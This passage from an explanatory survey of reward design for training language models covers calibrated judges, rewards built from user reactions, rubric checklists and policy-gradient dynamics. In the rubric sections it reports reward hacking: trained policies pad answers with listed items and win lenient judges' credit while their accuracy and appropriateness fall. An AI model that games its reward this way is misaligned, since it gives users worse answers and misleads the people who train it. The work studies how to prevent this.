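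Rho and Lee tested how to select finished answers, not how to train a policy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that in training with a group-mean baseline, a threshold subtracted from the rewards cancels like any other offset if every sampled response is an answer. The threshold can matter if the policy sometimes declines to answer, because it doesn't have to be subtracted from the reward for a refusal.

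### Rewarding the probability of being correct

In mathematics, developers can ask labellers whether an answer is right instead of whether they would accept it. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, start from a 26-billion-parameter judge that reads a problem and an answer and assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect". The judge never sees the reference answer. Since the order of the two options can affect its output, they run both orders and average the results to get a probability p. They then calibrate it with two fitted numbers:

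r = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

The number a scales the judge's log-odds, and b shifts them. The fitted values are a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, so a judge's probability of 50% becomes a reward of 0.36, and 90% becomes 0.85.

The paper's abstract describes this as calibration with about a hundred labels. That many labels were enough in its tests on fixed datasets, but the training runs used 1,024 labelled answers, written by four models other than the policy.

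They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 100 steps with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Only the reward differed between runs. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge from the same base model | 75.5% |
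| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% |
| Check against the answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at maths even when the rewards carry no information. In this experiment, the random-reward run gained almost nothing, so the calibrated reward must account for most of the 4.65-point gain. The comparison with the ordinary judge is less clear, because that judge had the same calibration labels and the 1.3-point difference is within the noise.

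The reward also stayed fairly well calibrated as the policy changed. Across 25,600 of the policy's training answers, the gap between the reward and the share of correct answers averaged 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the ordinary judge. The average reward never rose above the policy's accuracy, so the run showed no sign of reward hacking.

Subtracting the group mean doesn't cancel b, because b is inside σ, so it changes the gaps between the answers' scores. The labels determine b here, whereas the offset inside σ in the running example was arbitrary.

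The reward worked less well on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the original policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts, with partial credit for the steps before the first error. After 50 training steps, the policy trained with this reward scored 74.1% on MATH500, while a policy trained on the answer key scored 75.3%. One run of each can't establish a difference that small, but the policy trained with the reward was also less accurate on the training problems, and the researchers treat the shortfall as real.

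On these problems, the judge assigned answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. With partial credit included, correct answers scored 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32. Scoring with the answer key would give a gap of 1.

The cause resembles the rebalancing problem. About 36% of the answers in the calibration set were correct. If the hard answers differed only in how often they were correct, the drop from 36% to 17% would require lowering every log-odds by about 1. On the full training set, where the policy did much better, the rewards were slightly too low, which fits the same explanation. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers but haven't tested this.

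The evidence comes from one small policy and covers only maths. The judge is about 15 times larger than the policy and was built by the researchers' company, so part of the gain may come from a strong model teaching a weak one. Outside maths, answers that the judge scored above 90% before calibration were correct 91% to 94% of the time on general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% to 76% of the time on code and graduate-level science.

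### Learning from users' reactions

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids hiring labellers by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. A language model reads the message a user sent after each answer and classifies the reaction. Explicit rejection counts as 1, pointing out an error as 2, positive engagement as 3 and clear satisfaction as 4. The researchers dropped reactions that remained neutral, which left about 186,000 labelled answers.

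The reward model was trained by ordinal regression, a method for ordered categories with no fixed distance between them. For each answer, the model estimates the probabilities that the reaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected level. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30, the score is 2.65.

The scale runs from 1 to 4, so it has no zero. Reactions turn from negative to positive between 2 and 3, but 2.5 isn't quite the right cutoff, because taking an expected level treats the steps between levels as equal and the training method doesn't. For example, the answer with a score of 2.65 has only a 45% chance of a positive reaction.

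Scores on this scale seem more comparable across prompts. Peng and colleagues used 948 held-out conversations to test how often an answer that pleased its user scored higher than one that displeased a different user, usually on a different prompt. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on pairs. The test labels came from largely the same process as WildReward's training labels, with some checking by hand, so the comparison probably favours WildReward.

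The labels are a weak point. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The instructions allowed the labelling model to count an unclear reaction as positive if it rated the answer as good, so some positive labels reflect that model's rating rather than the user's reaction.

Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers corrected 572 labels of this kind, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the rate at which the smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. If so few labels can change the model's preferences this much, the absolute level of the scores is hard to trust on sensitive topics.

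Peng and colleagues also used the scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs instead of using rewards in a policy-gradient update. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of eight new answers. The average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs. This is good evidence that the scores rank answers well, but it doesn't test their absolute scale.

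### What each zero means

The three methods demand different things from people and measure different kinds of success:

| Method | What people provide | Where the scale changes meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option | Choices between answers, including rejection of all | At 0, labellers are as likely to choose the answer as to reject everything |
| Calibrated decision reward | Right-or-wrong labels on single answers | At 0.5, the answer is as likely to be right as wrong; 0 means certainly wrong |
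| WildReward | Ordinary conversations, which a language model then labels | Between 2 and 3, reactions turn from negative to positive |

The partial answer about the phone could pass all three. A labeller may accept it without noticing that half of it is missing, and a judge of correctness may find no false statement in it. The user may say thank you after making the backup and discover the omission only months later, when the phone breaks.

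People's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. The study included only models whose versions stayed fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and differences in the prompts explained little of the change. In 2024, though, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

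Fourteen pairs of models were often matched against each other in both years, and for these pairs the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in about five months. If we count ties as acceptances, this rise would correspond to a drop of about half a point in every answer's score in the outside-option model. That drop is as large as the gap between the complete and partial answers in the running example.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by estimating it from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting that estimate, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points. Developers who use an outside option could do something similar by giving each new group of labellers a fixed set of old answers to judge again.

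## Do checklists of criteria stop incomplete answers from scoring well?

Labellers can easily overlook the missing half of the partial answer. A written criterion such as "explains how to restore the phone from a backup" makes the omission much harder to miss. For requests whose answers no program can check, developers therefore sometimes replace the reward model with a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a judge model checks the answer against each criterion in turn.

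Training on rubrics makes models cover more of the listed criteria. But the usual way of adding up the criteria lets an answer miss the most important one and still score well. Three papers from 2026 also report policies that met more criteria after training while their answers got worse in other ways.

### How a checklist becomes a score

A developer writes a list of criteria for a prompt, or more often asks a language model to write it, and gives each criterion a weight w for its importance. The judge, another language model, reads the answer and returns a verdict s for each criterion, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

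r = Σ w·s / Σ w.

Some rubrics also list faults, such as naming a menu that the phone doesn't have. An answer then loses points for the fault or gains points for avoiding it.

The table shows a possible rubric for the phone question. The partial answer comes from the running example. The short answer explains both halves correctly in a few lines and adds nothing more.

| Criterion | Weight | Partial answer | Short answer |
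|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to make a backup | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Says where the phone stores the backup | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends Wi-Fi and a charger | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends regular backups | 1 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to restore the phone | 3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The partial answer meets four easy criteria but misses the critical one, and it still scores 0.7. That beats the short answer, which does everything the user asked. We can fix this by tripling the critical criterion's weight to 9, which lowers the partial answer's score to 0.44 and raises the short one's to 0.69. This works here because we know which criterion is critical and there are only five criteria.

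### When the judge gives credit too easily

A judge can also mark a criterion as met when it isn't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens as a policy learns. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, mostly using checklists from RubricHub, a dataset of rubrics written by language models. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judge's verdicts but didn't affect training.

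At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met were rejected by the whole panel. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Under GPT-4o-mini, the share rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

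The most common mistake was marking a criterion as met when the answer supplied only one of its two required parts. This accounted for 33% of the 53,447 cases where credit was wrongly given. A judge making this mistake would pass an answer on "explains how to back up and restore the phone" even if it explained only one of the two. Splitting the criterion in two makes it easier to judge, but the partial answer then earns points for the half it explains.

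### Criteria that only check what is there

Better judging didn't make the trained policy better overall. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

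Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this comes from the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which check that an answer is free of errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

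The researchers call this evidence correlational. It shows that the answers changed in the direction the weights favoured, but not that the weights caused the change. They also trained only one policy per configuration, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came closer to testing the cause. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical prompts and increased the weights of the absence criteria in one run. GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. With the heavier weights, the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. The answers stayed about the same length. The imbalance in weights is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although a heavier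 penalty can't help if no criterion covers the fault.

### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that incomplete answers can score well because the scores for each criterion are added together. It points out that in medicine, good advice about drinking water doesn't make up for missing an emergency. Its experiments keep the wording of the criteria fixed and change only how the verdicts are turned into a reward.

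One method puts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If W is the total weight of a group, the reward is

r = Σ W · (product of the verdicts in the group) / Σ W.

Suppose we put the two instructions from the phone rubric in one group and the three extra pieces of advice in another, each group with a weight of 5. The partial answer now scores 0.5 instead of 0.7, because it fails the first group. The short answer fails the second group and also scores 0.5. Grouping removes the partial answer's lead, but the group scores are still added together, so an answer can make up for failing one group by passing the other.

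The larger change is in how much reward the policy gains by improving. Suppose it explains the backup in 65% of its answers and the restore in 5%, and that the two are independent. Explaining the backup ten percentage points more often raises the average reward by 0.020 under the sum but by only 0.0025 under grouping, because grouping gives no reward for the backup unless the answer also explains the restore. Explaining the restore ten percentage points more often raises the average reward by 0.030 under the sum and about 0.033 under grouping.

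The paper's full method, ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description and add a failure clause. The clause gives a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains.

Before training anything, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

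| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item on the list without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, removing the key advice lowers the score by less than a point, about as much as harmless rewording raises it. Mentioning an item from the list raises the score by more than that. At this stage, grouping removes the gain from mentioning items but doesn't increase the penalty for leaving out the key advice. One likely reason is that many of these answers had already failed the group that contained the advice, so removing it couldn't lower their score for that group.

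The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, three times with each reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's prompt-specific checklists, which resemble the training rubrics. They measured appropriateness with HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which weren't used in training. One criterion is whether an emergency referral is clear instead of buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wasn't the training judge, scored both.

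| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |

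Training on the weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. One policy trained this way was told only "My baby has a fever". It wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Tripling the weight of critical criteria worked in the phone example but made no difference here, although this version also changed some other weights. Shorter answers barely helped either.

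Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. The criteria, prompts and training judge stayed the same, so this is good evidence that summing the scores for each criterion causes part of the loss. Giving partial credit for each group worked equally well, as did asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score, so the result doesn't show that groups must be all-or-nothing. In all three methods, no criterion earns a fixed number of points by itself.

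Very strict grouping leaves the policy with fewer batches to learn from. When the researchers merged everything into one group, all the answers to a prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches. Every advantage in such a batch is zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was slightly lower.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the original model's level. The original model's answers were short and cautious, so they scored well on appropriateness but met few of the detailed criteria. Two judges without a rubric also disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the original model. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 33% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

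The judge is another weakness. In ProRubric, it gives one verdict on a description with several requirements, and judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments often marked such criteria as met when an answer satisfied only some of the requirements. The appropriateness scores also come from a model. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, but on complex answers it was only 0.45, compared with 0.57.

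The effect of training on the weighted sum varies by field. In a separate test with criteria that applied to every field, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the unchanged criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording of the criteria seems to matter there too.

### Penalising content that isn't needed

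Ryu and colleagues change the reward in another way. They point out that a rubric measures recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains, but not precision, the share of the answer's content that is wanted and correct. A long answer can therefore gain points for recall without losing any for padding.

Their reward, FORK, splits an answer into sentences. Each criterion has one point of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If three sentences repeat the same instruction, each gets a third of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold chosen by the judge, and the judge separately decides whether it is factually correct. Precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. FORK combines it with recall R in an F-score:

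r = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R).

Here β sets how much recall counts compared with precision, and the two count equally at β = 1. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Unlike an ordinary average, the F-score stays low if either precision or recall is low.

The table shows the results on RubricHub's medical test prompts:

| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate |
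|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 7.1% with coverage alone to 74.1% with FORK. (The abstract gives higher starting win rates, 10.6% for the medical test prompts and 22.1% for HealthBench, but in the results those figures are for a method that adds new criteria during training.) Some of the gain may come from how closely the reward matched the test, because the judge that decided the wins was also told to value correctness, relevance and conciseness.

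FORK works well against padding, but it can still score a partial answer above a complete one. Suppose every sentence in the partial answer is necessary and correct, so its precision is 1. With a recall of 0.7, it scores 0.82 at β = 1. A complete answer with a recall of 1 scores only 0.75 if 40% of its sentences are unnecessary. At β = 1.25, which the researchers also tested, both answers score 0.79. That setting brought recall back to 35.8 and still kept precision at 49.0, so the choice of β determines how much an omission lowers the score.

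One of their comparisons supports the case against adding scores together. When they replaced the F-score with a simple average of precision and recall, precision rose by 2.1 points but recall fell by 6.3. The policy could make up for missing content with tidier sentences, much as an answer graded by a checklist can make up for a missing instruction with easy advice.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

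In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that training goes wrong mainly because the reward can't tell excellent answers from merely great ones.

The argument starts from the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Suppose we rank the reference model's answers to a prompt by true quality and use each answer's percentile, from 0 to 1, as its ground-truth reward. The proxy reward uses the same percentiles but may assign them to the wrong answers. The trained policy's average quality is then

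∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1, β is again the weight of the KL penalty, and q(u) is the true percentile of an answer to which the proxy assigns percentile u. With β = 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest proxy scores supplies 63% of the average, and the lowest tenth supplies less than 0.01%. An error among low-scoring answers hardly matters because the trained policy almost never writes them.

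The same thing happens in the running example. With β = 0.1 and the original scores, the best policy gives a complete answer 93% of the time. If the reward model scored the partial answer at 2.0 as well, that would fall to 8%. Changing the bad answer's score from −1.0 to 0 would not visibly change the 93%.

The theorem assumes that the proxy gives equal scores to answers of equal quality, which rules out the bias towards length or confidence that reward models often have. The assumption also limits how much harm a local error can do. If the proxy reverses the order of the best tenth of answers, even very strong optimisation ends with an answer at the 90th percentile of quality. Strong optimisation produces really poor answers only if the proxy ranks some of them near the top.

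Still, the argument suggests a practical way to write rubrics. GPT-4.1 drafts a list of criteria from the prompt, and a judge uses it to score a pool of answers. GPT-4.1 then looks at the two highest-scoring answers, finds what distinguishes them and revises the list. Repeating this step concentrates effort on answers that the current rubric can't separate.

In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one mentioned the urgent scan needed to confirm the diagnosis. Both answers had received identical verdicts under the original rubric, so no way of combining those verdicts could have separated them. After the rubric was revised to include the scan, along with a few other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. But even under the revised rubric, an answer loses only 2 of the 27 points for leaving out the scan.

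Zhang and colleagues used such rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and a weighted sum, then compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. With the first draft of the rubrics, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons on health questions. Revising each rubric with one pair of answers raised this to 22.4% when the pair came from a weaker model and 26.5% when it came from a stronger one. Four rounds of revision with strong answers from 16 different models raised it to 34.4%. In longer runs, models trained on the first drafts peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

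GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. The researchers chose this so that differences between two models' standards wouldn't affect the results, but it makes the win rates less independent. The policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. However, that score measures coverage, which rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while appropriateness fell sharply.

A rubric's accuracy on top answers doesn't fully predict the results of training. The first drafts agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors. Four rounds of revision using answers from one strong model raised this to 49.2%. Four rounds using answers from many models raised it only to 47.9%, yet these rubrics trained the better policy. The difference is small and may be noise. The rubrics from many models were more accurate on weaker answers, where accuracy should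 matter least according to the theory.

### Separating the two explanations

Adding up criterion scores in a way that misranks answers and failing to tell the best answers apart are partly the same problem. If the sum puts a padded answer without the key advice above a short correct one, the reward makes an error among its highest-scoring answers. Developers should combine the existing criteria differently if the sum is the main problem, or write better criteria if the existing ones can't distinguish strong answers.

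*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a partial test. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. It carried a lot of weight, between a fifth and a half of the original list's total. The table gives the appropriateness of the trained policies:

| | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
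| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 |

Each change helps with or without the other, so both the sum and the missing criterion seem to cause some of the damage. The added criterion has an unfair advantage because it requires nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria used in the test. It also wasn't designed to separate excellent answers from great ones.

A better experiment would test the two remedies separately and together. Researchers could train the same policy on the first-draft and refined rubrics from Zhang and colleagues, using each set once with a weighted sum and once with grouped criteria. They would keep the judge and prompts the same and score the results on physicians' criteria kept out of training. If the weighted sum causes appropriateness to fall, it should still fall when the sum is used with refined rubrics, and grouping should help with both sets. If poor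 discrimination is the cause, the refined rubrics should prevent most of the fall under the sum, and grouping should add little.

Grouping might make the reward better at ranking strong answers, so the researchers would need to measure how accurately each reward ranks them before training. They could then compare a summed reward and a grouped reward that rank strong answers equally well. If the grouped reward still trained a better policy, poor ranking of strong answers couldn't be the whole explanation. The test answers should include the long, padded ones that trained policies write, because the original model rarely produces them.

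## What happens in training when a mediocre answer earns a fair reward?

Suppose the partial answer about the phone keeps its score of 1.5. The complete answer still scores highest, at 2.0, but training a simple policy makes it rarer at first, and it can stay rare for a long time. This happens because the policy already writes so many partial answers.

### Why the best answer loses ground

A simple softmax policy gives each answer its own adjustable number, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total, so raising one logit makes that answer more likely and all the others less likely. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives how fast each logit moves when training follows the exact average update. For a single prompt, the speed is the answer's probability times its advantage. (The mean score appears in this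 formula whether or not the algorithm subtracts a baseline.)

| Kind of answer | Probability | Advantage | Speed of logit | Speed of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.0675 | −0.002 |
| Partial | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.5100 | 0.242 |
| Bad | 0.35 | −1.65 | −0.5775 | −0.240 |

To get the last column, we first average the logit speeds, weighted by probability:

0.05 × 0.0675 + 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.35 × (−0.5775) = 0.107.

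An answer becomes more likely only if its logit rises faster than this average. The complete answer's logit rises too slowly, so its probability changes at a rate of 0.05 × (0.0675 − 0.107) = −0.002. Although the complete answer has the largest advantage, the policy writes the partial answer twelve times as often, so the partial answer's logit rises about 7.6 times as fast.

The first step lowers the complete answer's probability only slightly. If we continue the calculation in small steps, though, that probability falls from 5% to just under 2%, while the partial answer's rises to about 97%. By then the mean score is close to 1.5, so the partial answer has almost no advantage. The complete answer still has an advantage of about 0.5, but at a probability of 2% its logit moves at a speed of only 0.01, so the policy recovers very slowly.

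If the reward model had scored the partial answer at −1.0, the same as the bad one, the complete answer's probability would have risen from the start, at a rate of 0.010, and reached 50% in less than one-fifteenth of the time.

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) traces this effect to work from 2020 by Mei and colleagues, who called it the softmax gravity well. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain what keeps the well deep. The partial answer has a positive advantage only because bad answers pull the mean below 1.5. Once the policy writes almost nothing but partial answers, the complete answer's logit grows faster than the partial answer's only if

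π(complete) / π(bad) ≥ (r(partial) − r(bad)) / (2 · (r(complete) − r(partial))).

In the running example the right-hand side is 2.5 / (2 × 0.5) = 2.5, so complete answers have to be at least 2.5 times as common as bad ones. At the start, bad answers are seven times as common as complete ones. If the partial answer scored 1.9 instead of 1.5, the required ratio would be 14.5. The closer a mediocre answer's score is to the best score, the harder it is to train the model to stop giving that answer.

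Mei and Osband give an example of three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with 94% of its probability on the worst answer, 5% on the middle one and 1% on the best. Ordinary policy-gradient training shifts probability towards the middle answer and then needs over 7,000 steps to move away from it.

### Which scoring mistakes do harm

If a fair score for a mediocre answer can hold training back, an unfairly low score might speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out when this is true. They call any difference between the proxy reward and the ground-truth reward an error, and sort errors by their effect on how fast the ground-truth reward rises:

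| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad answer, which is reward hacking |
| A bad answer, more common than the best one, scores above average but below the best | Harmful: the policy can stall on the bad answer |
| An answer has the wrong score, but the score is below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is the best answer |
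| An answer that the policy hardly ever writes has the wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre answer, more common than the best one, gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

A below-average score is usually harmless because it lowers the answer's logit, and how far the score falls below average makes little difference to the outcome. In the setting Shang and colleagues analyse, the average proxy reward never falls during training, so an answer that starts below the average stays below it.

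Errors on rare answers matter little because an answer's effect on the update scales with its probability. The researchers prove that two policies stay close if their rewards differ only on sufficiently rare answers. However, their proof requires these answers to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the guarantee is much weaker for long runs.

The partial answer can fall into either of two rows. If half the instructions are worth 1.5, scoring them lower is a beneficial error. But if the user needs the restore instructions, and without them is no better off than with a bad answer, then a score of 1.5 is a harmful error. The reward model would still rank the complete answer first, and nobody would see any reward hacking. Labellers who overlook the missing half would produce this error.

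Developers could also lower the scores of mediocre answers, for instance by giving no reward to answers that fail to beat a reference answer. Whether this helps depends on how likely the policy is to produce the best answer and on how the answers are related.

### How long the delay can last

Shang and colleagues' main theorem compares two training runs that start from the same policy. One uses the true rewards, which include a mediocre reward for one answer. The other is identical except that it gives this answer the lowest reward. The first run takes longer to get close to the top reward if the best answer is rare enough at the start, and the delay grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero.

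The proof follows the same steps as the phone example. The mediocre answer gains probability while the best answer loses it, until the mediocre answer has nearly all of it. The policy can then move away from the mediocre answer only at a speed proportional to the best answer's small remaining probability. If p is the best answer's initial probability, the first run takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while the second takes at most another constant times p^(−1). As p approaches zero, the difference grows without limit.

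The exponents are close, though, so making the best answer ten times rarer raises the first bound about twelvefold and the second tenfold. The assumptions are also narrow. There is one prompt, with one best answer, one mediocre answer and a set of equally bad ones, and learning about one answer doesn't directly affect another's logit. If the rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad answers must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best answer must have a probability below about one in a million.

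The constants are loose too. If "close to the top" means within 0.1 of the best reward, the first bound exceeds the second only when p is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. A particular answer of several hundred tokens can easily be that improbable, but developers usually care about a whole class of good answers, which is far more likely. The theorem therefore shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long, but it doesn't predict how long the delay will be in an ordinary training run.

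The researchers simulated training with five possible answers and the same rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the three bad ones. The mediocre answer started with a probability of 50% and the best with 5%, 10% or 15%, while the bad answers shared the rest. With the true rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the mediocre answer got −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. The rarer the best answer was at the start, the larger the difference in training time.

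These starting points are far outside the theorem's assumptions, so the effect doesn't depend on extreme rarity. The same pattern appeared when the researchers estimated each update from a sampled answer instead of calculating it exactly.

### When the partial answer is a stepping stone

So far, each answer has had its own logit. But a language model uses the same weights for every answer, and the partial and complete answers share their first half, so an update that makes one more likely may well make the other more likely too.

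Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each answer y a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(y). The logit is the inner product of this vector with the policy's weights, and it moves at a speed of

Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all answers z, and A(z) is the advantage of z. If all vectors have length 1, the inner product is 1 for identical answers and 0 for unrelated ones. A negative value means that making one answer more likely pushes the other's logit down.

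In the running example, a little similarity between answers changes the result. If the complete and partial answers have an inner product of 0.1, and the bad answer is unrelated to both, the complete answer's logit speed rises from 0.0675 to 0.0675 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.1185. The average speed is now 0.114, so the complete answer's probability rises from the start, but only barely.

The researchers prove that with a negative inner product, the policy stalls for longer, and from some starting points its reward never exceeds the mediocre answer's, even though weights exist that would make the best answer almost certain. With a positive inner product, and under certain conditions on the lengths of the vectors, the mediocre answer no longer causes this delay. But if the similarity is high enough, each update that penalizes the mediocre answer also makes the best answer less likely, and the policy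 never makes the best answer more likely than the mediocre one.

This limits any advice to mark partial answers down. Explaining how to make a backup is probably a good start towards explaining both steps, so the partial answer may lead to the full one, but a shortcut that avoids the hard part of a problem may lead away from the full solution. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases. The similarity that matters is the similarity between answers inside the policy, not how alike they look to a reader.

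Mei and Osband leave the rewards alone and change the update. They multiply each answer's contribution by

σ(advantage × surprisal / η),

where surprisal is −log of the answer's probability and η is a temperature that sets how sharp the weighting is. Rare answers with negative advantages then count for very little. As η approaches zero, they drop out entirely, along with every other answer below the average. In the running example, dropping the bad answer's contribution changes the complete answer's initial rate from −0.002 to +0.0005.

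Mei and Osband prove that this method avoids the trap when each answer has its own logit. They also construct a counterexample in which different prompts push shared weights in conflicting directions, and the policy settles on a poor compromise. Nevertheless, a small neural network trained on images of handwritten digits recovered from bad starting points faster with the new update. This result is encouraging, but the task is very different from a language model writing whole answers.

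### Judging a reward model by its harmful mistakes

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which counts all wrong rankings equally. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected answer still scores below the average of the policy's own answers. They reason that training shouldn't make such an answer more likely, so overrating it does little damage.

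Harm-aware accuracy can leave out mistakes that matter. If the reward model scored the complete phone answer at −1.5, below the bad answer's −1.0, the average would be 0.475. Harm-aware accuracy would not count this mistake because the bad answer is below average, even though training would push the complete answer down too. The underlying theory makes an exception for the best answer, but a measure based only on which answer people preferred can't show whether that answer is the best available.

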